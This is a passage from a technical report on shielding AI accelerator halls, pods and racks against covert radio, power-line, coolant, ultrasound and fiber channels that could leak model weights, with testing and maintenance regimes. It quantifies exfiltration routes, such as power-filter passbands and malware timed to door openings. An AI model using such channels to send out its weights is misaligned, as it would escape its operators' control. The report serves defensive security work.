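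This cabinet suits ordinary servers but cannot house an accelerator rack. Its two power filters carry 16 amperes each, or about 7.7 kW in total at 240 volts, while a GB300 rack draws 135 kW. The cabinet is only 1 m long on the outside, and the rack is 1.2 m deep. A shielded accelerator rack would have to be a new product, with water connections and much larger filters. Retrofitting would require disconnecting each rack to put metal underneath it. But service would be simple, since a technician who opens the doors exposes only one rack and could shut it down first.

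MIRI proposes a sheet-metal enclosure around the eight accelerator racks of a pod. It uses about 68 m² of panels, which would weigh roughly half a ton at a thickness of 1 mm. The panels cover at least five sides, and metal sheets under the racks could replace a full floor. Cables, water and air pass through channels with at least two right-angle bends, and more sheets separate neighboring racks. MIRI chose this design because it is easy to retrofit, and relies on jamming and monitoring to make up for its weaker shielding. The design is untested, and an incomplete floor could easily keep its shielding below the 50 dB class.

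The panels would shed less than 10 kW of heat to the surrounding hall, under 1% of the pod's 1.25 MW, so water must carry the rest. The panels block ultrasound in air. MIRI estimates a loss of about 88 dB through a single metal panel, because sound passes poorly between air and steel.

Operators install a cluster pod by pod and could shield it the same way. Taking one pod out of service removes 1.6% of the cluster's capacity. Technicians can walk into the enclosure to work on the racks, but an open door leaves a gap in the shield. WBDG, an online guide to US government building practice, describes the usual remedy, an entrance with two doors in series so that one is always closed.

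### Modular rooms and welded buildings

A bolted modular room is a better-tested way to enclose a pod. NAVFAC specifies panels of 19 mm plywood or hardboard with thin steel sheet glued to both faces. Steel channels clamp the panel edges together, with screws every 75 to 100 mm, and installers tighten every screw to the same torque. A pod-sized box measuring 6 by 4.2 m and 2.5 m high, built from panels 1.2 m wide, would have nearly 120 m of joints and need roughly 1,200 to 1,600 screws. All 64 pods would need between 75,000 and 100,000 screws.

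Sources differ on how much shielding modular rooms provide. NAVFAC recommends them where about 50 dB and a short service life are enough, though its template asks for 60 dB. Krieger Specialty Products credits them with more than 100 dB when new, compared with more than 50 dB for foil and more than 120 dB for welded steel, and says all of them degrade with age. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* also says modular systems can reach 100 dB up to 10 GHz. The lower and higher figures can both be right, because 100 dB requires near-perfect contact along every joint, which is easier to achieve on the day of the test than after years of vibration and door use. 60 dB is the safer planning figure unless the operator is prepared to keep testing and repairing the room.

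Crews can assemble such a room inside an existing building and take it apart later. The floor is the hard part because it goes under the equipment. If the racks are already in place, the operator has to lift or move them, or accept a weaker joint around their bases.

Welding replaces most joints with continuous metal. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011) requires 100 dB of attenuation for radio waves up to 10 GHz and 60 dB for magnetic fields at 14 kHz. It forbids using conductive tapes and gaskets to reach those levels. The steel is often thicker than the radio performance requires, because thin sheet warps or burns through during welding. The heat can also twist a door frame until the door no longer seals, and a pinhole or debris in a weld can cause a leak. Welding next to working accelerators would be hazardous, so this method is mainly suited to new construction.

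Larger shields have structural problems that small rooms don't have. Building columns must either pass through the shield with a continuous weld or stand inside a metal sleeve. A 60 m steel wall grows about 14 mm when it warms by 20°C, which can crack welds where a column holds the sheet in place. An older Unified Facilities Guide Specifications template for US military projects requires designs that also allow for settling and earthquakes.

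Builders have solved these problems at the scale of an AI hall. According to the Navy's 1988 handbook, many systems needed more than 1,858 m² of shielded floor. A more recent example is a two-story utility building in Cedar Park, Texas, with about 84,000 square feet (7,800 m²) of floor. ETS-Lindgren's *Public Utility* describes its walls of bolted steel-clad panels and its floor of welded steel plates. The builders welded the drains into the floor from the start because nobody could reach them after construction. A separate test team checked the finished shield using a modified version of the 80 dB standard for nuclear pulses. The building is good evidence that shields this large can be built, but much weaker evidence that they block the fast signals of accelerator links, because the standard stops at 1 GHz and the account is the supplier's own.

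The utility building doesn't settle the question of heat either. Its power service is rated at 6.5 MW, or about 0.8 kW per square meter on average. The reference cluster draws 78 MW on 3,000 m², or 26 kW per square meter. An AI hall therefore has to pass twelve times as much power and heat through its shield, in less than half the floor area. Its metal walls and roof could be much the same as in Texas, but it would need different openings to carry the extra power and heat.

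### From 512 racks to one hall

In the reference cluster, many small boxes do not need far more metal than one large box, because they do not enclose the walkways between them. The table assumes six-sided shields in all three cases and one optical cable per network port. The rack boxes measure 0.8 by 1.4 by 2.4 m with two doors each, the pod boxes have the dimensions given above and two doors, and the hall measures 50 by 60 by 6 m with eight larger doors.

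| Shielded unit | Enclosures | Shield area | Doors | Length of door seals | Accelerator-network cables crossing the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | 512 | 6,600 m² | 1,024 | 6 km | 74,000 |
| Pod | 64 | 6,500 m² | 128 | 900 m | 74,000 |
| Hall | 1 | 7,300 m² | 8 | 60 m | None |

Shielding the whole hall takes almost the same area of shielding as shielding individual racks, but only a hundredth of the length of door seals. Rack-level shielding also leaves out the 514 support racks, and covering them would double the area and the number of doors. A hall shield keeps the network between accelerators inside, so only the site's outside connections have to cross it.

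The one serious weakness of a shielded hall is that everyone who works on the machines is inside the shield with them. A technician's phone can record a signal a meter from a rack and then be carried out the door, which even 100 dB of steel shielding around the building does not prevent. Rack and pod enclosures keep most staff outside the shield. They also ensure that a damaged seal exposes only one rack or pod instead of the whole cluster.

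The pod's smaller size is also an advantage. The pod box occupies about 25 m², and NAVFAC's templates for bolted and welded rooms both cover enclosures of less than 50 m². For anything larger, NAVFAC tells designers to consult its engineering office before they begin. A pod enclosure can therefore use established designs for its walls and doors, while a hall shield needs a custom design from the start. Shielding a hall that is already full of racks would also require emptying the building to lay the floor.

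## Power, coolant, air and fiber openings in a shield

A shield around an AI cluster has to let in power, water, data and people without letting radio signals out. Two US military contract templates, both issued by NAVFAC in May 2026, specify how to treat each opening. *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Shielding* (2026) covers welded shields against nuclear pulses, and the TEMPEST template covers bolted rooms. By default, the HEMP template requires 100 dB of attenuation only up to 1 GHz, so some of the openings it allows are far too wide to stop the higher-frequency signals of accelerator links.

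### Tubes too narrow for radio waves

A radio wave can travel along a metal tube only if the tube is wider than roughly half a wavelength. In a narrower tube, the field dies away exponentially from the mouth inward. Engineers call such a tube a waveguide below cutoff, and they use it wherever air, water or glass fiber crosses a shield. The 1988 handbook from Naval Facilities Engineering Command gives the formulas. In metric units, a round tube filled with air has a cutoff frequency of

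f_c ≈ 176 GHz / D,

where D is the diameter in millimeters. A tube of length L weakens a wave of lower frequency f by about

32 × (L / D) × √(1 − (f / f_c)²) dB.

Well below cutoff, the square root is close to 1, and each diameter of length adds about 32 dB.

An empty 100 mm pipe has a cutoff of 1.76 GHz, so it blocks almost nothing at 2 GHz. If it is five diameters long, it attenuates signals by about 160 dB at low frequencies and 131 dB at 1 GHz. For 100 dB of attenuation at 1 GHz, NAVFAC requires tubes to be at most 101.6 mm wide and at least five diameters long, which leaves a margin of about 30 dB.

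Both templates forbid wires, louver rods and any other conductor inside the tube. A conductor down the middle turns the tube into a coaxial cable, which has no cutoff and carries every frequency.

### Air vents

A honeycomb vent is a panel of small metal tubes packed side by side. The narrowest cell NAVFAC lists is 3.17 mm wide and, treated as a round tube, has a cutoff of about 55 GHz. In the thickest listed panel, 25.4 mm, it attenuates signals by about 250 dB at 10 GHz and 110 dB at 50 GHz, which is near the top of the copper links' frequency range. A 6.35 mm cell in a panel of the same thickness provides about 120 dB at 10 GHz but lets a 50 GHz signal through. In a real panel, poor joints between the cells or around the frame would leak far more than cells below cutoff.

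A pod that still relies on air for part of its cooling needs 12 m² of vents, or about 1.4 million of the smallest cells. The vents would add little to the fans' load. NAVFAC limits the pressure drop to 5 pascals at 3 m/s, so pushing 15 m³/s through an intake and an exhaust panel takes about 150 watts. Space is the bigger problem, because the vents would fill nearly a quarter of the pod's walls.

Rear-door heat exchangers avoid most of this. Moving the remaining 0.29 MW into water takes about 300 liters per minute of coolant per pod, on top of the existing 1,000. The enclosure then needs fresh air only for technicians, and the TEMPEST template's minimum of two vents, each 300 mm square, may be enough.

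A vent may need both honeycomb against radio waves and a bent duct against sound. Each bend in MIRI's proposed air ducts would weaken ultrasound by an estimated 15 to 25 dB, whereas honeycomb does not stop sound. Bends do much less against radio waves in a wide metal duct, because the walls reflect the waves around the corner.

### Why water spoils the tube

Water slows radio waves about ninefold and shortens their wavelength by the same factor, because its permittivity is about 80 times that of air. Filling a 100 mm pipe with water lowers its cutoff frequency from 1.76 GHz to about 0.2 GHz. The 800 MHz memory signal from the BitJabber experiment, which an empty pipe would block, can travel down the water-filled pipe.

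Water also absorbs radio waves, and the absorption rises steeply with frequency. At 25°C, it is about 25 dB per meter at 800 MHz and more than 3,000 dB per meter at 10 GHz. The shielding is weakest at frequencies too high for the tube to block and too low for the water to absorb strongly.

NAVFAC limits water openings to 13.4 mm in diameter, which puts the cutoff near 1.5 GHz even when the tube is full of water. About 56 such tubes carry as much water as one 100 mm pipe. The table compares the options, using the handbook's formula below cutoff and the absorption of pure water at 25°C above it.

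| Frequency | 100 mm pipe, air, 0.5 m long | 100 mm pipe, water, 0.5 m long | 13.4 mm tubes, water, 67 mm long | 13.4 mm tubes, water, 0.5 m long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MHz | 159 dB | 138 dB | 159 dB | Over 1,000 dB |
| 300 MHz | 157 dB | 2 dB | 156 dB | Over 1,000 dB |
| 800 MHz | 142 dB | 13 dB | 134 dB | 1,000 dB |
| 2 GHz | None | 78 dB | 15 dB | 115 dB |
| 10 GHz | None | Over 1,000 dB | 220 dB | Over 1,000 dB |

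Tubes of the minimum length, five diameters, satisfy the pulse template up to its 1 GHz limit but provide too little attenuation around 2 GHz. Half-meter tubes provide at least 110 dB at every frequency. Warm water absorbs less than cool water, perhaps 40% less at 45°C, so the return pipe needs longer or narrower tubes. At the pod's flow rate, the longer bundle would take only about 100 watts of pumping power, but narrow tubes also catch debris.

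A long metal pipe can provide the same attenuation without a bundle. In a 100 mm pipe, cool water absorbs at least 4 dB per meter at any frequency above cutoff, so 25 m of unbroken metal pipe provides 100 dB. Both templates specify closed metal piping inside the shield, with conductive joints throughout. A rubber hose to a rack leaves a gap in the metal, because radio waves can enter the water through the rubber.

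### Pipes and coolant as conductors

A metal pipe that passes through a loose hole in the shield acts like an antenna, picking up signals inside the room and radiating them outside. Blocking the inside of the pipe does not prevent this, because the currents flow on its outer surface. A continuous weld or braze around the pipe lets these currents flow into the shield. The Naval Facilities Engineering Command handbook would prohibit clamped, threaded or gasketed connections at the wall, because their contact surfaces corrode.

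Some current still gets out, because small leaks elsewhere create voltages on the outer face of the shield, and any attached pipe can carry the resulting current away. NAVFAC therefore requires a non-conductive section at least 152 mm long in every pipe, duct and drain, within 51 mm of the outside of the shield. The handbook suggests PVC pipe, or PVDF, a tougher plastic, for hot liquids. The plastic also lets radio waves escape from the water, so they must be blocked before the coolant reaches it, and a long metal pipe outside the wall no longer helps.

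The plastic section works better on an air duct than on a water pipe. At the coolant conductivity MIRI assumes, the water in a 100 mm pipe bridges the gap with a resistance of about 19,000 ohms. At 100 MHz the water acts mainly as a capacitor, and its impedance falls to roughly 40 ohms, compared with more than 3,000 ohms for air. The plastic section therefore does little against radio-frequency currents on a full coolant pipe, and the weld at the wall matters more.

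MIRI also proposes grounding the water to the enclosure, since a hidden transmitter could apply a voltage directly to it. The narrow tubes ground the water along their whole length. In an ideal metal tube, a slowly varying voltage in the water falls by about 42 dB for each tube diameter of length. Corrosion films or protective coatings would insulate the water from the metal and weaken this effect.

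### Ultrasound in the coolant

None of these measures stops ultrasound, which travels easily through water and pipe walls. MIRI cites an experiment that sent 19.2 kb/s through two 5 mm steel plates with 100 mm of fluid between them. A related study reached 4 Mb/s through steel, water and steel, though the signal crossed the layers instead of traveling along a pipe. These results suggest that a heat exchanger between two water loops is a poor barrier to ultrasound, because only thin metal separates the loops.

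MIRI proposes letting the coolant water fall through open air into a tank. About 0.1% of the sound energy crosses from water into air, and about 0.1% of that crosses back into water, for a total loss of about 60 dB. The air gap also breaks the electrical path. A transparent tank would let inspectors see that nobody has run a cable through the coolant line.

A tank that drops the coolant through air is simple in principle but awkward at this scale. A thousand liters per minute would fall as a solid column, which would carry both sound and current, unless a spray plate broke it into drops. The coolant also loses the loop's pressure as it falls. If restoring it takes 200 kilopascals, each tank needs more than 3 kW of extra pumping power, and a pod needs a tank on both its supply and its return. The coolant also picks up oxygen from the air, which speeds up corrosion. MIRI cites no test of such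 a tank. The channel requires planted transducers, so an operator who worries only about malware on stock hardware can leave the tanks out.

### What a power filter blocks

A power filter is a chain of coils and capacitors in a metal case. The coils resist rapid changes in current, while the capacitors divert them to the case and the shield. NAVFAC requires one filter for every conductor, including the neutral. By default, it specifies an insertion loss (the amount by which a filter weakens a signal on a wire) of 100 dB from 14 kHz to 1 GHz.

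Filters often attenuate less in service than in factory tests. The standard test puts 50 ohms on both sides of the filter, but a real power supply line has a much lower impedance. Early field measurements cited by the Naval Facilities Engineering Command (NAVFAC) showed 20 to 30 dB less attenuation than required from 14 kHz to several megahertz. Heavy load currents can also saturate the coils' magnetic cores, which raises the frequency at which the filter starts to work. The standard test measures filters under load only from 100 kHz to 20 MHz. NAVFAC says filters that meet their rating under load below 100 kHz usually weigh two to three times as much as those that don't.

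The filter also needs a low-impedance connection to the shield. Gabrielson's *Assessing the Need for Shielding at Secure Data Processing Facilities* gives the impedance of a 20-foot (6 m) ground wire as about 38 ohms at 1 MHz. A filter that relied on such a wire could not divert signals effectively.

Filters also burden the power system:

- **Voltage drop and heat.** The pulse template allows a drop of 2% at full load. If resistance causes the whole drop, filters at that limit would turn 25 kW per pod into heat, or about 1.6 MW for the cluster.
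- **Leakage current.** The capacitors draw current even when the racks are idle. The pulse template allows up to 30% of the rated current, which raises the total at full load by about 4%. The handbook warns that without solid grounding, these currents can help create dangerous voltages between the enclosure and the building.
- **Distorted current.** Computer power supplies can draw current in a distorted waveform that overheats filters. Where the distortion is substantial, NAVFAC recommends loading filters to only half their rating, which doubles the number needed.

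The TEMPEST template limits leakage to less than 1 mA. If that means alternating current, it allows only about 10 nanofarads of capacitance at 277 volts and 60 Hz. At 14 kHz, such a capacitor has an impedance of about 1,200 ohms and diverts very little. A buyer who wants strong filtering at low frequencies probably has to accept much more leakage.

### What a power filter lets through

Every power filter lets through a range of frequencies, called its passband. The passband must include the supply frequency of 50 or 60 Hz, and MIRI says it must extend to at least ten times that frequency to avoid significant power loss. Commercial TEMPEST-grade filters typically have a passband in the kilohertz range.

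MIRI calculates that an attacker could send at most 10 kb/s per cable through a power filter with a 10 kHz passband if the signal is as strong as the noise, and 67 kb/s if it is 20 dB stronger. Across a pod's 64 power cables, that adds up to between 640 kb/s and 4.3 Mb/s. At those rates, a terabyte of weights would take between three weeks and five months to leak. Both signal strengths are assumptions, and the attacker would need to read every cable separately. Still, a power filter cannot hold a pod to 1 kb/s by itself, so MIRI proposes adding noise to the power lines.

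Changes in load that last for seconds pass through any filter. When a pod draws 10% more power, the extra 125 kW has to come through the wall unless something inside has stored it. A load that rises and falls once a second produces small components at 59 and 61 Hz, right beside the supply frequency that the filter must pass. The filter's capacitors store far too little energy to hide the change. If each of a pod's 256 filters contained 50 microfarads, together they would store about a kilojoule, enough to cover the extra load for 8 milliseconds. Only energy storage or control of the load can smooth out such slow changes.

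### Many low-voltage feeds or a few high ones

The number of filters depends mostly on where the transformers are. If they are outside a building shield, the cluster's 85 MW peak would cross the wall at 415 volts, as roughly 118,000 amperes per phase. The handbook suggests parallel filters of 200 amperes or less for large loads. At 200 amperes each, the wall would need about 2,400 filters, or 4,700 if operators load them to only half their rating.

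At 34,500 volts, the same power takes about 1,400 amperes per phase. Six feeders, two of them spare, would have 18 conductors. The transformers, perhaps 40 at 2.5 MW each, would have to stand inside the shield. They would take up floor space, add nearly a megawatt of heat if they lose 1% of the power, and bring high-voltage maintenance crews into the protected area. The filters would also have to be specially designed, because NAVFAC lists line voltages for power filters only up to 480 volts.

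A power line still needs a filter even if it passes through a transformer. Gabrielson explains that radio-frequency signals on a building's wiring cross the utility transformer to the high-voltage feeder, through the magnetic field at low frequencies and through the capacitance between the windings at high frequencies. The feeder can then act as a very long antenna.

Gabrielson also reports a US rule that exempted domestic facilities from TEMPEST countermeasures if they drew more than 100 kVA on average. The reference cluster draws almost 800 times that. However, the rule concerned accidental leaks, which are hard to trace to one machine in a large building, whereas malware can repeat a known pattern until a receiver picks it out.

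A transformer in every pod would reduce the power openings in its shield to three conductors, but it would crowd a 25 m² room. Operators could instead bring one large 415-volt feed through the wall and divide it among the racks inside. This would take about 40 filters of 200 amperes per pod, compared with 256 filters if 64 separate cables, each with three phases and a neutral, passed through the wall. A future 800-volt direct-current supply would help further, because its filters would not have to pass 60 Hz and their capacitors would draw almost no steady current.

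### Fiber, and the light inside it

Glass fiber carries data through a shield without carrying electric current, so it needs no filter. NAVFAC recommends converting voice, data and alarm lines to fiber before they reach the shield. Fire alarm circuits that check for ground faults are particularly hard to filter, because the filter makes them report a fault that isn't there.

A fiber cable must contain no metal reinforcement or armor, and it must pass through a waveguide below cutoff, a metal tube narrow enough to block signals below its cutoff frequency. The cable's plastic and glass lower that frequency, though much less than water does. A tube 8 mm wide and 40 mm long would hold four typical 3 mm cables and weaken a 10 GHz signal by about 110 dB. A pod's 1,152 cables would fill 288 such tubes. A 50 GHz signal would still get through. Blocking it would take tubes about 1.5 mm wide. Each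 could hold eight bare fibers, but technicians would have to strip and splice more than 9,000 fibers per pod.

The light in the fiber is harder to control. MIRI points out that malicious hardware could send data on an extra wavelength that the defender's monitor does not detect, or hide it in the timing or polarization of normal traffic. An attacker outside might also use a network fiber as a microphone to pick up sound from inside the enclosure. Commercial instruments send light into a fiber and measure the fiber's vibrations over kilometers, with an acoustic bandwidth of up to 50 kHz.

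Converting a fiber's optical signal to electrical form and back at the shield boundary blocks most covert signals carried in the light itself. Equipment that the defender controls receives the data and retransmits it on a new beam, so no light passes directly between the two sides. Both converters should sit inside the shield so that only glass crosses the wall. Messages hidden in the data or in packet timing can still get through, and blocking them requires network controls.

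The equipment needed depends on the workload. MIRI expects a self-contained pod that only runs finished models to need a handful of transceivers (modules that convert between light and electrical signals), and estimates hundreds per pod for training. The reference cluster would need more, because converting all 1,152 cables in a pod takes two 400-gigabit transceivers per cable, or 2,304 per pod and 147,000 in total. At an assumed 10 watts each, they would draw 1.5 MW. A cheaper option is to have one sensor check many fibers in random order and keep its capabilities secret, but this deters attackers without blocking the channel.

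### Doors and vestibules

NAVFAC's pulse template requires evidence that a door design has survived 100,000 openings, with shielding tests before and after. NAVFAC's TEMPEST template advises caution about doors tested to fewer than 50,000 openings, but itself requires a test of only 5,000. The 2011 NAVFAC template for welded rooms also requires 5,000.

The difference matters most for a busy hall. If staff make 500 passages a day through four vestibules, each with a door at either end, each door opens 125 times a day. It reaches 5,000 openings in 40 days and 100,000 in a little over two years. A pod door that opens four times a day takes more than three years to reach 5,000.

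In a vestibule, an electric interlock keeps both doors from opening at once. The pulse template requires a manual override for emergencies and an alarm that sounds while both doors are open. The interlock must also unlock if its backup power fails, so guards need to watch the doors during such an outage. The alarm only has to reach 45 decibels at 3 m, which nobody would hear over the 85 decibels of a traditional data hall, so an operator should specify a louder alarm or send the signal to the guards.

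A pod can use its two doors as a vestibule, but then it has only one exit. Putting a door at each end gives technicians a second exit but opens the shield whenever somebody enters. Since most pod visits are for maintenance, shutting down the racks before opening the door may be simpler.

### Counting the openings

The table shows the number of main openings for the reference cluster if air circulates inside the shield in both designs. Each pod receives 64 low-voltage power cables, and the building receives six 34,500-volt feeders. The building's pipes are 300 mm wide, and its vents and 24 outside fiber cables are assumptions. Sprinklers, drains and the support racks' power cables would add to the totals.

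| Opening | One building shield | 64 pod shields |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 18 conductors, 18 filters | 4,096 cables, 16,384 filters |
| Coolant | 16 pipes | 128 pipes |
| Narrow tubes inside those pipes | 9,300 | 9,300 |
| Air vents | 8 | 128 |
| Fiber | 24 cables in 6 tubes | 73,728 cables in 18,432 tubes |
| Doors | 8 | 128 |

The building has about 60 power and fiber openings and the pods have about 23,000, counting each power conductor of the building, each power cable of the pods and each fiber tube as one opening. Fiber tubes make up four-fifths of the pod total. The number of narrow coolant tubes is the same in both designs because both use the same amount of water.

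Small leaks also add up. Each pod in the design has about 360 openings, and if they all leak the same power, a distant receiver gets 26 dB more than from a single opening. If each tube and filter only just meets a 100 dB requirement, the pod as a whole may therefore fall well short of it.

NAVFAC wants pipes, fibers and wires to enter through one area, where staff can watch them closely. This suits pods, because a factory could build 64 identical entry panels and test each one before shipping. The building shield would need far fewer parts, but its high-voltage filters and large pipe bundles would be custom designs.

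## Testing a shield and keeping it effective for years

A leaking shield looks the same as a sound one, and the leak doesn't affect the computers inside. *MIL-STD-188-125-1*, the 80 dB standard for protection against nuclear electromagnetic pulses, therefore requires tests at handover and throughout the building's life. Shields against covert channels also need repeated testing, with a stricter pass mark, because an attacker can choose the frequency at which the shield is weakest.

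### An acceptance test

Testers compare the signal between two antennas with and without the shield in the way. Step 1 and the formula in step 5 come from *MIL-STD-188-125-1*, and steps 2 to 4 come from NSA 94-106.

1. **Reference reading.** The testers set up the antennas 3.05 m apart in the open, with no reflecting object except the ground within three times that distance. They record the received voltage V_ref at each frequency, then switch the transmitter off and record the noise. The reference must exceed the noise by at least 20 dB more than the required shielding, so proving 100 dB takes a range of 120 dB.
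2. **Magnetic readings.** With loop antennas on opposite sides of the wall, 61 cm apart plus the wall's thickness, they measure at 1, 10 and 100 kHz and at 1 MHz.
3. **Electric readings.** At the same spacing, they measure at those four frequencies and at 10 MHz.
4. **Plane-wave readings.** They measure at 100 MHz, 400 MHz, 1 GHz and 10 GHz. The transmitter stands at least 6 m from the wall where space allows, and the receiver can come as close as 5 cm.
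5. **Calculation.** If V is the voltage received through the shield, then

shielding effectiveness = 20 log₁₀(V_ref / V).

A drop from 100 millivolts to 1 microvolt is 100 dB. Each kind of reading needs its own reference, taken with the same antennas at the same spacing.

IEEE 299, the civilian test method, works in much the same way. NAVFAC's template for welded rooms lists only five frequencies for it, from 150 kHz to 400 MHz, with an instruction to specify more if the shield has to block microwaves. The IEEE method extends to 18 GHz. The buyer therefore has to write the test frequencies into the contract, and for accelerator links they should reach about 50 GHz. Some suppliers already test nearly that high. ETS-Lindgren's *RF Shielded Doors RFD-AWD* (2026) rates a door at 100 dB at 1 GHz, 80 dB at 10 GHz and 70 dB at 40 GHz.

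The pass mark for a shielding test matters as much as the choice of frequencies. *MIL-STD-188-125-1* uses 380 frequencies, 150 of them between 100 MHz and 1 GHz, but lets up to 10% of the readings in each tenfold frequency range fall short, as long as no three in a row do. That is reasonable against a nuclear pulse, which spreads its energy over a wide band, but malware could transmit on one of the failed frequencies. The NSA specification rates the enclosure by its lowest reading, which is the right rule for covert channels, but it tests only four plane-wave frequencies and could easily miss a weakness in a narrow band. A good test for covert channels would combine the closely spaced frequencies of the first standard with the lowest-reading rule of the second.

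### Transmitter inside or outside

IEEE 299 puts the transmitter outside the shield, while NSA 94-106 puts it inside if possible, to imitate a leak. If testers swapped the two antennas and changed nothing else, the reading would stay the same, because an ordinary metal shield weakens a signal equally in both directions.

In practice, the two antenna positions are not exactly interchangeable. With the transmitter inside, waves bounce around the room and reach every joint, and the tester can move the receiver along the outside of the wall, where an attacker's antenna would be, to find where they come out. With the receiver inside, reflections can make a reading too high or too low, depending on the receiver's position. In a pod-sized box of 6 by 4.2 m, these reflections produce resonances starting at about 44 MHz. The box is also too small to hold a transmitter 6 m from the wall.

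When a hall is full of running machines, the test transmitter almost has to be inside and the receiver outside. A receiver among the racks would pick up the machines' emissions at full strength. The shield weakens those emissions, along with the test signal, before they reach a receiver outside, so the interference there comes mainly from broadcast and mobile signals. The transmitter still needs a license, and NAVFAC warns that authorization for military projects can take a very long time.

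### Finding leaks along the seams

Antenna tests show how much leaks out, but crews need a faster way to find the faulty joint. A seam-leak detector drives a current of about 100 kHz across one face of the shield while a technician moves a small magnetic probe along the seams on the other. Where a joint conducts poorly, the current goes around it, and some of the current's magnetic field comes through. NAVFAC's pulse template requires a probe that can locate a leak to within 6 mm. Crews must repair any spot where the reading jumps by more than 10 dB. They must also check every weld this way, because welds that look perfect can still leak.

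A crack parallel to the current barely disturbs it. IIT Research Institute's *Cost Assessment for Shielding of C3 Type Facilities* (1980), a study of military command buildings for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, therefore calls for three passes, each with the current connected to a different pair of diagonally opposite corners. The study also found that irregular shields are hard to test. If a retrofitted shield follows both sides of existing interior walls, some areas carry so little current that the detector loses sensitivity.

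A joint that passes at 100 kHz can fail at higher frequencies. The wavelength at 100 kHz is 3 km, so a slit 1 cm long hardly radiates. By the rule of thumb for slits, such a slit would limit a shield to about 104 dB at 100 kHz but to less than 4 dB at 10 GHz. A 100 kHz test can also fail a joint that works at higher frequencies, because two overlapping sheets with a thin film of corrosion between them may block a 100 kHz current but act as a capacitor that conducts well at 1 GHz. IIT Research Institute therefore recommends antenna tests in addition to the seam scan.

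NAVFAC wants tests at three stages: while crews are joining the metal, after they finish the shield but before anything covers it, and when the building is ready for use. Crews have to lay the wires for the test current before they install the floor, because nobody can get underneath it later.

### Counting test points and crew time

The pulse template specifies a reading every 3 m along joints, at every corner of the enclosure, at several points on each door and vent, and at all remaining openings. The table applies these rules to the hall and pod shields of the reference cluster. It assumes that the hall's steel sheets measure 1.2 by 2.4 m and that a crew needs 15 minutes to test each point at all frequencies. The scan times use IIT Research Institute's probe speed of 30 cm per second, halved for the ceiling and upper walls.

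| | One building shield | 64 pod shields |
|---|---|---|
| Joints to scan | 9 km | 7.7 km |
| Scan time, three passes | 38 hours | 32 hours |
| Points on joints and corners | 3,060 | 3,070 |
| Points on doors and vents | 120 | 1,660 |
| Points on power, water and fiber openings | 40 | 22,700 |
| Total points | 3,200 | 27,400 |
| Eight-hour days for one crew | 100 | 860 |

The scan times don't include setup or repairs. The template also limits each test area to 400 m², so crews would divide the hall into at least 19 areas. About 1,250 of the hall's points are on the floor, where testers could use antennas only if there were a space underneath.

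Metal walls take about the same effort to test in both designs, so the difference comes from the openings. If testers treat each pod's fiber tubes as one panel and its power filters as another, with five points per panel, the pod total falls to 5,500 points and 170 crew-days. Testing every entry panel at the factory would make that shortcut much safer. NSA 94-106 specifies fewer tests on plain walls, at least one per 180 square feet (17 m²), or about 440 points for either design, plus the tests at joints and openings.

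Pods are easier to take out of service for testing than a whole hall. Testing one pod takes 3 to 13 crew-days, and the other 63 can keep running in the meantime. Operators would not shut down a whole hall for 100 days, so several crews would have to test it from outside while it runs.

### How shields decay

Doors are usually the first part to fail. Dirt and corrosion build up on their contacts, and daily use bends the metal fingers. NAVFAC requires latches and hinges on welded rooms to last 10,000 cycles without adjustment or loss of shielding. A hall door that opens 125 times a day reaches 10,000 cycles in 80 days. Doors without latches are easier to use but may lose more shielding over time.

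Few before-and-after measurements of shielding have been published. *Protection Maintenance and Surveillance*, a chapter of a US Army Corps of Engineers manual, lists ten likely sources of decay but gives no measured losses. The most useful figure is the Army result mentioned earlier, a loss of up to 15 dB in four months for some types of door. This is a worst case for those doors and doesn't describe whole buildings. But if the door is the main leak and the signal is already well below the noise, losing 15 dB raises the possible data rate about 32-fold. A channel held to 1 kb/s would then carry 32 kb/s, and a terabyte of weights would leak in 8 years instead of 250.

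The rest of the shield decays for other reasons:

- **Corrosion.** Moisture attacks seams and gaskets, especially where different metals touch. Tin plating helps, but paint on a contact surface insulates it.
- **Movement.** Welds can crack as the building warms and cools. Neither of NAVFAC's templates for welded shields covers the expansion joints that a large enclosure may need.
- **Floor loads.** The template for welded rooms suggests a floor rating of at least 1,950 kg/m². A rack weighing 1.5 metric tons, an assumed figure, puts about 2,100 kg/m² on its footprint, and its wheels concentrate the load further while crews roll it into place.
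- **Failed filters.** If a capacitor in a power filter fails as an open circuit, the power stays on and nobody notices that the filter has stopped working properly. The pod design has more than 16,000 filters in which this could happen.
- **New holes.** The Corps of Engineers chapter gives the typical case of someone drilling through the shield to run a cable. The cable then carries signals out at every frequency.

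An open door leaks more than a worn one, and malware can wait to transmit until the door opens. In ten minutes at BitJabber's 300 kb/s, it could send about 22 megabytes, a tiny fraction of a terabyte of weights but far more than enough for a key. Average shielding over a day is therefore a poor measure of protection, and the door interlocks have to work every time.

### Monitoring and maintenance

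*MIL-STD-188-125-1* requires built-in equipment that can detect significant changes in the shield, such as a permanent loop antenna or fixed points for injecting current. Commonly, loops outside the shield create a field and loops inside pick up what gets through. This shows whether the shield has changed since the last full test, but it doesn't measure shielding effectiveness in decibels. An operator could watch for outward leaks by putting the source inside and the sensors near the doors and entry panels.

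The standard allows up to seven years between full retests, which is much too long for doors, given the Army result. IIT Research Institute estimated that a building with five shielded doors needs 1 person-hour a week for inspection, 8 a month for cleaning and 40 every six months for testing. This comes to about 46 hours per door per year. At that rate, the 8 hall doors need about 365 hours a year and the 128 pod doors about 5,800, which is the work of three full-time employees. Shielding every rack separately would require 1,024 doors and 23 full-time employees to maintain them.

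These were planning estimates from 1980, and a fixed schedule suits neither a busy hall door nor a pod door that opens four times a day. The number of openings is a better trigger, and under NAVFAC's template the door's intrusion alarm system should record it. The study's plan also included replacing the main entrance doors every five years and less-used hinged doors after ten. According to the Corps of Engineers chapter, sliding doors with inflatable seals need far less maintenance than doors with spring fingers.

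Sites control new holes mostly through paperwork and local tests. NAVFAC requires written permission for any opening not on the approved drawings, even a screw hole. Under the pulse standard, staff label every part the shield depends on, review design changes before approving them, and retest the affected area after any breach. US military contracts can also require a written upkeep plan, for which the government maintains a template, *Hardness Maintenance (HM) and Hardness Surveillance (HS) Plan* (2021).

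### When the hardware changes every few years

Military planners expected the shield and its contents to change little for a long time. IIT Research Institute assumed a shield would last at least 20 years and recommended recording a baseline once all equipment was in place, so that later readings could reveal any deterioration. An AI operator may replace the racks several times in that period. New racks reflect radio waves differently, so the old baseline no longer applies. Staff would need to take readings just before removing the old racks and again after installing the new ones, without changing the shield in between.

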